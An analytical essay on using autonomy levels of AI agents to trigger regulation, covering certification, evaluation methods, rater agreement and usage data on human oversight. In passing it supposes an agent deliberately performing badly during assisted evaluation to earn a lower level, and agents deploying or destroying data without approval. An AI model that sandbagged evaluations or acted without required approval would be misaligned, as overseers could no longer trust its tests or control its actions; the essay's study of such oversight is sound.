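| Read-only, unsupervised | 0.01 | $10 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Payment, supervised | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | 0.1 | $100 |
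| Payment, unsupervised | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000 |

The supervised payment agent has an expected loss 1,000 times that of the unsupervised read-only agent, even though it makes a tenth as many errors and people catch nine in ten of them. To bring its expected loss down to the read-only agent's ten cents, reviewers would have to miss no more than one error in 10,000. Yet a scale based on human involvement would rank the read-only agent higher, and a trigger based on that scale could require an outside audit of the read-only agent but not of the payment agent.

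Removing supervision multiplies either agent's expected loss by ten, while replacing the read-only agent with the payment agent under the same supervision multiplies expected loss by 10,000. An autonomy level can therefore be a good guide to how much risk increases when a company stops supervising a particular agent, but it can be misleading when deciding which of two agents needs more precautions.

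A single scale suits cars better than AI agents, perhaps because two ordinary cars on the same road can do roughly similar damage, so who is watching the road accounts for more of the difference in risk. California's rules account for larger differences in possible damage by requiring far more test miles for heavy commercial vehicles than for ordinary ones. The possible damage varies much more among AI agents than among cars and trucks.

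The formula covers one action at a time, so it understates the effect of autonomy. If the unsupervised agent reads 10,000 documents a day and the supervised one makes ten payments, each agent has an expected loss of $1,000 a day. An agent that doesn't wait for people can do far more in a day, so autonomy may raise the total loss through volume alone.

Some harm also appears only when many decisions are added together. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. The loss from any one rent decision could be too small to worry about, and a person who approved each rent might see nothing wrong. More supervision of individual actions would do little to prevent this kind of harm.

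### Older objections to a single scale

The US military had some of these problems with drones and other unmanned vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. The board made this recommendation because it concluded that the armed forces used autonomy too little, not as a precaution. It attributed the underuse partly to the word "autonomy", which made some military leaders imagine computers acting out of control.

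The Defense Science Board objected that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission, when it may navigate by itself while a person controls its other functions. In place of levels, the report proposed examining each design from three points of view:

- **People:** which tasks of the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander the computer should take over or share.
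- **Time:** how that division should change between phases of a mission and after surprises.
- **Trade-offs:** what an improvement in one part of the system costs elsewhere.

The trade-offs bear most directly on risk. For example, a system that gives more precise results in familiar situations may become brittle in unfamiliar ones. The report associates more autonomous platforms with new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. So the task force thought autonomy could be dangerous, but attributed the danger to how designers added autonomy and what they overlooked. The proposal had some influence, since Bornstein (2015) repeated it in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a defence department briefing.

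Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, welcomed the report and took the criticism further. They argue that "autonomy" combines at least two properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. The two can come apart:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
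|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine has more freedom than it can handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | The machine is a burden on its operators | Under-reliance: the machine could do more than people allow |

Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers, which NASA controlled closely through a large team of engineers because a mistake would have been costly. Over-trust matters more for precaution. If the coding agent may change any file without asking, it is over-trusted with tax rules it doesn't understand but perhaps not with the layout of an invoice. A scale of human involvement puts the agent at the same level in both cases because it is equally free in both. Zheng and colleagues' separate scales for permission and capability are a way to detect such a mismatch.

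Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels can't be ordered consistently, because it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. Competence also depends on the setting. A home thermostat works very well on its own, but wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Their two properties, competence and freedom, still leave out the size of the possible loss. A payment agent with both will occasionally make a mistake, which may cost a million dollars.

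They recommend designing machines for interdependence, so that people can observe, predict and redirect what a machine does while working with it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had earlier made interdependence central to what they called coactive design. Their 2011 paper, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, criticised other approaches for relying on levels of autonomy to divide up the work.

This is good advice for a designer, and a regulator could turn parts of it into duties, such as making an agent show its plan in a form the engineer can follow. But neither the three points of view nor interdependence shows where a duty should begin. The critics were trying to improve military and robotic systems, so they did not need such a boundary.

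### Profiles with four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the levels but rate an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy is the agent's ability to affect its environment. Goal complexity runs from no goal, through goals that the agent must divide into parts, to goals that it generates itself. Generality runs from no ability at any task to ability at every human cognitive task. The four ratings together form the agent's profile.

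The efficacy rating combines how much an agent can change and the type of environment it acts in. In a simulated environment, the operator can often reset everything. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
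| Nothing, observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They illustrate the profiles with four systems, some now old: AlphaGo, which plays Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
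|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, so a trigger at autonomy level 3 would apply the same duty to a program that can only play Go and a system that can operate a computer. Their efficacy ratings differ. Each of the three systems other than AlphaGo has the same number for autonomy and efficacy. Four hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that autonomy is a reasonable proxy for risk unless the system is confined to a setting where it can do no harm.

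A regulator can use each dimension for a different purpose. Autonomy helps determine how closely people should watch an agent, from periodic reviews at level 1 to continuous monitoring with a means of override at level 4. Efficacy indicates how much harm the agent could do, and therefore which safety requirements it needs. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. A long plan that balances several aims is much harder to judge than a summary, which anyone can compare with one that a person wrote. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough.

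Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's position on full autonomy also depends on the other dimensions. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned with what people want and significantly limited. This position is easier to defend than a ban on every fully autonomous agent, because it could allow one that runs in a sealed simulation.

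The efficacy ratings don't fit many AI agents well. When the coding agent deploys a faulty release to customers, none of the three environments applies, because nobody can simply reset the result, no person stands between the agent and its effect, and the agent touches no physical object. The same is true of the payment agent without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet as acting mainly in a mediated environment, but note that it can affect the world more directly through other software. They present the ratings as rough guides that need further work and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. These additions seem necessary for software agents.

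### What a trigger gains and loses

Six levels on each of four dimensions give 1,296 possible profiles, and a regulator has to decide which safeguards each one requires. Assessors also have more to disagree about. If two assessors agreed on each dimension for 90% of agents, and their disagreements were independent across dimensions, they would agree on the whole profile for only 66%.

Some of the dimensions have no settled measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the number of steps in a plan or from how long the task takes a person. For efficacy, they mention "empowerment", a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Empowerment may be a poor guide to harm, because a payment agent that can only accept or reject a transfer could get a low score however much money is involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave choosing and validating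 measures to future work.

Researchers haven't agreed on the dimensions either. Lassiter and Bent use five: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, compiles its own list of attributes, with separate entries for autonomy and goal complexity. Both lists support the view that autonomy is only part of what matters, but a company could reasonably ask which one it will have to satisfy.

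A profile can produce a simple trigger if a rule reduces it to one result, but that result depends heavily on the rule. Adding up the four ratings would let low generality offset high efficacy, even though a machine is no safer because it does only one dangerous thing. Using the highest rating, as the TrustX framework does with its own twelve scores, would put AlphaGo in the same tier as ChatGPT-3.5, since the highest rating for each is 3. Requiring safeguards only when both autonomy and efficacy are high would exempt AlphaGo, but also the supervised payment agent, which has an expected loss of $100 per action.

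I think a two-step rule would work better. Whether an agent needs safeguards would depend on the possible loss, and which safeguards it needs would depend on its autonomy level. The read-only agent would need few safeguards even without supervision, while the payment agent would need them at every level. For the payment agent, the rule would require evidence that approvals catch errors if a person approves each payment, and automatic limits and continuous monitoring if no one does. This rule uses only two dimensions, and it uses autonomy levels for what they describe best, the protection people still provide.

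The two-step rule would miss some dangers that a full profile might catch, such as a general-purpose agent that causes small losses in many sectors at once. Agents would also need regular reassessment, because a new tool can change an agent's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. But an outsider can check part of the assessment without relying on the developer's description. For example, a bank can confirm that an agent's account allows no payment above $500, although it is much harder to confirm that the person approving those payments would notice a wrong one.

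## Testing a claimed level before deployment

A developer who rates a coding agent at Level 3 is predicting how it will behave with future users. Carmakers make a similar prediction when they assign levels to their own driving features, and SAE International says no complete set of tests can verify those levels. An agent is in some ways easier to test than a car, because a tester can give it the same job hundreds of times in an isolated copy of a company's systems. It is harder to determine the agent's level from those runs.

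### How a developer would get a certificate

Feng and colleagues describe an autonomy certificate as a digital document that applies to one set of technical specifications (the agent's model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. The developer submits the agent and an autonomy case, and the certifier tests privately whether the agent meets the objectives in the case. If the agent meets them, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If not, the certifier asks the developer to revise the agent, the case or both. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it. The developer repeats the procedure after a change to the specifications or the environment, though the certifier may be quicker when the change is minor.

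The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case. It states objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Suppose the software company wants its coding agent certified at Level 4. One objective might be that the agent never deploys code without an engineer's approval. The argument would be that the deployment tool rejects any unapproved request, and the evidence would be the tool's configuration and the logs of runs in which the engineer refused approval. The scope would be one repository and one deployment tool.

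Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help people who combine agents from several developers. If every agent in a system is at Level 1, they will all wait for instructions. If every agent is at Level 5, they may communicate so little that people struggle to steer or audit the system. Evaluators would also use certificates to decide what to examine, concentrating on long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5 and on how the agent decides when to ask for help at Levels 2 and 3.

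The renewal rule is demanding because it applies to new tools, new models and rewritten prompts. A new tool that can alter a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval, and the old tests don't cover them. A company that adjusts its agent's prompt every week would need about fifty renewals a year, and Feng and colleagues don't define which changes are minor enough for the faster route.

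Autonomy certificates were only a proposal when Feng and colleagues described them in 2025. The closest existing practice they cited was in web security, where Cloudflare issues certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded which standards the makers of 30 prominent agents claimed to meet, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for information security. Its database has no field for autonomy certificates, although Feng worked on both projects. A certifier may have issued one, but autonomy certificates do not seem to have been established in the market at the end of 2025.

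### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" that a certifier could use to determine an agent's level. A standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, can help with the tasks and records what help was necessary, whereas most benchmarks make the agent work alone.

The evaluator first chooses a success threshold, $T$. In the first round the agent gets no help. If it reaches $T$ on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5. Otherwise the standby user acts as an approver in the second round, as a consultant in the third, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches $T$. The evaluator then compares the record of the user's involvement with the descriptions of the levels.

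Suppose the coding agent gets these results on a set of billing faults. The figures are invented.

| Round | Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.62 |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 0.74 |
| 3 | Consultation | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the agent passes in the third round and is at Level 3. With a threshold of 0.7, the same agent is at Level 4, and with 0.6 it passes in the first round and is at Level 5. Feng and colleagues don't recommend a value for $T$, so two certifiers could follow their procedure correctly and rate the agent two levels apart.

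Developers would also want different thresholds depending on what the level is for. If higher levels bring more duties, a developer gains from a strict threshold, because an agent that fails the early rounds gets a lower level and needs fewer safeguards. The developer could even make the agent perform badly when working alone. If the level instead limits how freely the agent may work, the developer gains from a lenient threshold. A regulator using one test for both purposes would have trouble choosing $T$.

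Chance also affects the result. If the 0.62 comes from 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10 either way, so the agent's true rate could easily be below 0.6. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 would take roughly 2,300 runs. That may be practical when the agent works alone, but in the later rounds somebody has to answer its requests. Feng and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting at the level the evaluator expects, then moving up or down. An AI standby user would be cheaper than a person, but it might read every request carefully when a busy engineer would not.

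Requiring the agent to pass every main task is stricter than requiring a minimum average. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on four tasks and 45% on a fifth averages 85%, but it fails the fifth task even at a threshold of 60%. If the fifth task is refunding customers, the certifier's decision on whether refunds count as a "main task" could change the agent's level as much as the choice of threshold.

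The result also depends on who helps. An engineer who knows the tax rules may raise the agent's success rate to 0.85 in the third round, while a new colleague raises it only to 0.78. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent would be at Level 3 with the engineer and at Level 2 or below with the new colleague. In tasks where human help makes performance worse, more help might never get the agent over the threshold.

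### Design or capability

Because Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, they say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement the agent requests. But their procedure measures how much involvement the agent needs to succeed, and an agent can request more or less help than it needs.

Suppose a competent agent's software blocks every deployment until an engineer approves it. Working alone, the agent repairs the fault but stops at the deployment and fails the task. It passes when an engineer approves its deployments, so the evaluator places it at Level 4. That level matches the agent's design because the block is part of the system the evaluator runs.

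An agent that never asks for anything, deploys whatever it writes and is right 30% of the time would fail the first round. If the standby user can help only on request, it would also fail every other round, and the test would give it no level. If the user steps in anyway and does much of the work, the agent may pass at Level 2. It would then be certified as a collaborator, although in use it would send faulty releases to customers without consulting anyone. Bradshaw and colleagues call this over-trust, and a trigger based on the test would require fewer safeguards as a result.

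The reverse problem arises when a developer installs a better model. If the first coding agent's success rate without help rises from 0.62 to 0.82, the agent moves from Level 3 to Level 5 at a threshold of 0.8, even if the company has not changed the agent's permissions or when it asks for input.

"Maximum level" can mean the highest level at which an agent works well enough, like the capability ceiling that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil, or it can mean that the agent will not act more independently than stated. The assisted evaluation mostly provides evidence for the first, but an autonomy case has to establish the second.

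A certifier could test the second meaning more directly by refusing approvals, leaving requests unanswered and setting tasks that involve a consequential action the developer didn't list. These tests don't need a success threshold, because they check whether the agent stops. But it is hard to prove that it always will. If an agent never deploys without approval in 300 independent runs, the certifier can be 95% confident that the rate of unapproved deployments in runs like these is below about 1%. At 1,000 jobs a month, that would allow up to about ten unapproved deployments a month. A deployment tool that rejects unapproved requests is stronger evidence, because the certifier can inspect the rule itself.

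Other evaluators measure capability and call it autonomy, some openly. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex group in which its success rate passes a threshold. It describes this level as a "capability boundary". *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has an AI evaluator score records of agents' work from 1 to 5. The score falls as the user has to steer more, but any task the agent clearly doesn't finish gets a 1, so an agent that destroys a database without asking and never completes the job would get the lowest autonomy score.

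*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of AI agents for supply chains, comes closer to testing design. Its experiment adds a description of one of Feng and colleagues' five levels to an agent's standing instructions. At Level 1, the agent may not carry out its own suggestions without approval, while at Level 5 it must keep trying until it gets past any obstacle without involving the user. The experiment varies the level at one tier of the system at a time and holds the other tiers at Level 3. This is a sensible way to find out what a level changes, since everything else can stay the same. It also shows that someone could easily change a declared level after certification by editing a few lines of text.

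A simple count may be more useful than either kind of score. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns agents for chemistry, suggests reporting a mandatory human-intervention rate beside the level:

$$R_H = \frac{\text{number of mandatory human approvals}}{\text{number of consequential decisions}}$$

If the coding agent makes three consequential decisions (which rounding rule to use, how to change the billing code and when to deploy) and needs approval only for the last, its rate is 0.33. An agent that needs approval for all three has a rate of 1, although both could be at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A certifier can calculate the rate without judging how good the agent is at fixing tax errors. But the certifier still has to decide which decisions are consequential. If choosing the rounding rule doesn't count, the first agent's rate rises to 0.5.

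### Reading the code

Testers may not want to run an unfamiliar agent, since it could do damage during the test. Cihon and colleagues tried reading the code instead. They looked at ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They chose the five most popular applications and five others they considered significant. Three raters scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, two about the agent's possible impact and three about oversight.

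| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on interactions | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
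| Human-in-the-loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The raters mostly searched for particular settings, such as the one in AutoGen that controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it might finish, or never. This takes little work, and Cihon and colleagues hope that AI-assisted grading could extend the method to every open-source AutoGen application. They also found that most developers kept the framework's default settings. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that runs an agent's code in an isolated container. The people who write a framework's defaults therefore have a large influence on how autonomous the finished agents are.

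An agent's settings can still suggest more human oversight than there is. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if its developer has also set up an automatic reply, it can continue after a delay without an answer. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without any human input.

Two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, had roughly this arrangement, with one agent that involved a person and others that worked alone. The scoring rules put mixed settings in the middle category, but the raters agreed to place Dream Team at the higher end for human involvement and GraphRAG at the lower end. The difference may be justified, since a person can supply the main input in one application and only a fallback in another. But someone who saw only the scores would think the two had opposite designs.

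Code inspection also misses anything that depends on the model's judgement. If the coding agent's instructions tell it to ask before any consequential action, the code would show the instruction, but not whether the model can tell which actions are consequential. Cihon and colleagues list further gaps: how an agent adjusts to its user, how it behaves in a complex environment, which outside services it depends on, and how its actions change its surroundings over time. They propose comparing scores from code inspection with tests of running agents, which would show how much these gaps matter.

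### What the agreement figures mean

Raters who guessed would sometimes agree by luck, especially if most items belonged in the same category. Kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with two raters and 100 items. Each rater passes 90 items and fails 10, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, both would pass an item with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which means that 90% agreement is only moderately better than chance here. If both raters passed everything, kappa would be undefined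 because their ratings would not vary.

That example uses Cohen's version, which is for two raters. Fleiss' version handles three or more by averaging the agreement over pairs of raters. Cihon and colleagues report an overall value of 0.64, just inside the range conventionally called "substantial", which starts at 0.61. Human-in-the-loop and orchestration also reach that range, but environment, observability and actions do not.

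Raters' agreement on actions and on human-in-the-loop may differ much less than the kappas of 0.30 and 0.65. If the individual ratings for actions were spread like the final scores, with eight applications rated higher and two in the middle, chance alone would produce 68% agreement. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for human-in-the-loop gives about 84%. Still, Cihon and colleagues found actions hard to rate, because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. This is a problem for a trigger, since what an agent can do determines how large the loss could be.

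Ten applications is also a very small sample, and kappa is unstable at that size. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Their kappa was 0.74 with a weighting that counts small disagreements less, and 0.53 without it. Changing one rating would have moved the weighted figure by about 0.13.

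Weighted agreement scores give partial credit for near misses, so they can obscure disagreements that matter for triggers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two authors independently rated how much 20 participants delegated to an AI, on a five-level scale. Their ratings never differed by more than one level, which gave a respectable weighted kappa of 0.65, but they chose the same level only half the time. A one-level disagreement is minor in a study of working habits, but under a trigger it could decide whether a company needs an outside audit.

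The same two-digit figure can thus describe different situations, and some evidence is much easier to rate. When the researchers in that study answered narrower questions about how participants planned, carried out and reviewed the work, they agreed 91% of the time. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports even better agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 between researchers using a five-level autonomy scale, but they were rating how much autonomy software developers said they would accept, not how much an agent had. Raters can therefore apply a five-level scale consistently to written statements, but working out a level from an agent's code or a long session of work seems much harder.

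### Levels assigned from public information

Most outsiders don't have an agent's code or a private copy to test. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used published information and correspondence with developers to build *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agents. They found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks.

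The edition by Staufer and colleagues covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025, and the AI Agent Index website still presented it as the current edition in June 2026. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its level on Feng and colleagues' scale. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and opened accounts where they could, but they ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The researchers disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields (under 3%) and settled these by discussion. This rate isn't comparable with the kappa figures, because the second researcher was checking an existing answer and many fields recorded simple facts such as the price.

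Most agents got a range of levels.

| Agent | Levels | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1–4 | In one mode it only plans, while in another it takes many steps without approval |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | It works alone in places but needs approval for sensitive steps such as a purchase |
| Perplexity Comet | 4–5 | It continues without further approval once a user has started it |
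| HubSpot Breeze, during design | 1–3 | The user sets up the agent with some help from the AI |
| HubSpot Breeze, once deployed | 5 | An event can start the agent, which may then work without approval |

These ranges are accurate, but they make a trigger hard to apply. If safeguards start at Level 4, Claude Code needs them in one mode and not in another, and the user can switch between the two at any time. Its developer couldn't truthfully submit an autonomy case for "Level 3 and no higher" without removing the more independent mode. A regulator could apply the trigger to the highest available level, but then someone who uses the agent only for planning would face the same safeguards as someone who lets it work unsupervised.

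For agents like Breeze, it is also unclear who should apply for the certificate. HubSpot supplies the platform, and its customers decide what the agent does and what starts it. The agent needs approval by default, but customers can change that. A certificate for the platform would have to say Level 5, even for a customer who has kept every approval in place. A certificate for each customer's agent would be more informative, but the customer can't inspect the underlying model and HubSpot can't foresee every use. Of the 30 agents in the index, 13 are business platforms of this general kind.

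Outsiders also lacked much of the safety information. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

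The gaps were larger for the types of agent that tended to have higher autonomy levels. Staufer and colleagues could not fill in 66% of the safety entries for business platforms and 60% for browser agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. Four agents that could run autonomously, including Breeze, had no documented way for a user to stop them. An outsider therefore could not confirm from the documentation that these agents had an off switch, which is the user's only control at Level 5.

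Missing information doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test or left out a control, and the index distinguishes between "none" and "none found". Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. 23% responded in any form, and developers made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

### What an outsider can check today

How much an outsider can check depends on the kind of access the developer gives and how specific the claim is. The table lists six claims that the software company might make about its coding agent.

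| Claim | What an outsider would need | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot deploy without approval | The settings of the deployment tool | Conclusive for the current settings, if the agent has no other way to deploy |
| It waits if nobody answers | The code, and runs in which nobody replies | Good for the tested version |
| People can stop it | A trial of the off switch | Good for the tested version |
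| It asks before every consequential action | Many private runs with unexpected tasks | An upper limit on how often it fails to ask |
| It is at Level 3 overall | An assisted evaluation or several raters | Depends on the threshold, the tasks, the helper and the raters |
| The engineer reads what the agent asks them to approve | Records from actual use | Nothing before deployment |

The first three claims are about controls, and a competent outsider with access could check them this year. The fourth is about the model's judgement, which testing can only sample. A numbered trigger relies on the fifth, which is the hardest to settle before deployment because it combines the other claims with choices the certifier has to make. Public documents help check the first three only when the developer has described the controls accurately.

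A certifier could therefore start with a narrower claim than an autonomy level, such as that the coding agent cannot deploy code without an engineer's approval. The certificate would lapse if the company changed that rule. A regulator could make removing the control a checkpoint, requiring further safeguards before the company lets the agent deploy alone. Assessors would be more likely to agree on whether the control had been removed than on whether the agent had moved from Level 3 to Level 4, but the developer would still have to give them access to check.

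## Measuring the autonomy agents exercise in use

Model providers hold many of the records that show how people oversee agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents running on the company's Claude models.

### Two partial views

One of Anthropic's two data sources was Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, so it can measure how long the agent works before it stops and how often the user interrupts. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

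The other source was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Thousands of customers use it for many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It therefore examined individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, along with the instructions and conversation before each one. If the coding agent that fixes the tax rounding used this API, Anthropic could see one call that edits the billing file and another that deploys the change, but it couldn't link them. It also couldn't see whether an engineer checked the change in a separate program before release.

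Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy constraints, so Claude classified it. They checked its classifications against internal data where possible.

### How long Claude Code works alone

A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months of the study. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

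An extreme turn in Claude Code therefore lasts about 60 times as long as a typical one. An assessor who looked only at the median would conclude that Claude Code hardly works alone. The longest turns matter more for precaution because a mistake has more time to spread during a long unattended run.

Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn without being less independent, while a more ambitious job makes the turn longer. The longest turns grew steadily, without sharp jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that regular users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work. This is plausible but not conclusive. The published curve is a seven-day average, which softens jumps, and users may need weeks to discover what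 a new model can do.

Anthropic's own staff also went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

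Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the interruptions are a sign that people are still watching. Anthropic also mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step.

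The most experienced group also used the agent unusually heavily. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run. The interruption rate doesn't measure how well people were watching, because the 91% of turns without an interruption could include mistakes that nobody noticed.

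This change in habits is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale because the agent takes more actions without permission, but its user is also more active during the work. A user who approves everything automatically has given up the approver's role at Level 4. If the same user interrupts to correct the agent, they are using the Level 3 consultant's power to pause the agent and request changes.

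Claude Code also limits how much it does alone by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

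### A million tool calls rated by Claude

Claude scored each of 998,481 tool calls in the API data from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic set no strict criteria for the points in between and relied on Claude's general judgement. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for measuring how autonomous any one action is, and an autonomy score of 7 doesn't correspond to a level on any published scale.

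Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table shows some of the groups it listed for high risk or high autonomy.

| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
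| Deploying bug fixes to web applications in live use | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |

These are extreme cases, so they can't show how closely risk and autonomy are correlated overall. Still, a trigger at an autonomy score of 7 would cover the meeting reminders but not the chemicals.

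Some of the scores are debatable. Claude rated cryptocurrency trading as less risky than deploying bug fixes, although a trading agent can lose a lot of money quickly. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

Across the whole sample, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

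The 73% is probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a message somebody wrote. If one in ten of Claude's reports of involvement were wrong, the true share would be about 66%.

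"In the loop" can also mean many things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect the finished work, and sees different information in each case. The paper gives the example of a user who approves a general plan and so can't catch an error in one of its detailed steps. The 73% combines all these arrangements, which would be at different levels on most scales.

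The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample and counts small and large irreversible actions equally. It may also leave out lasting harm from actions that a rater would classify as reversible, such as a faulty release of the billing software.

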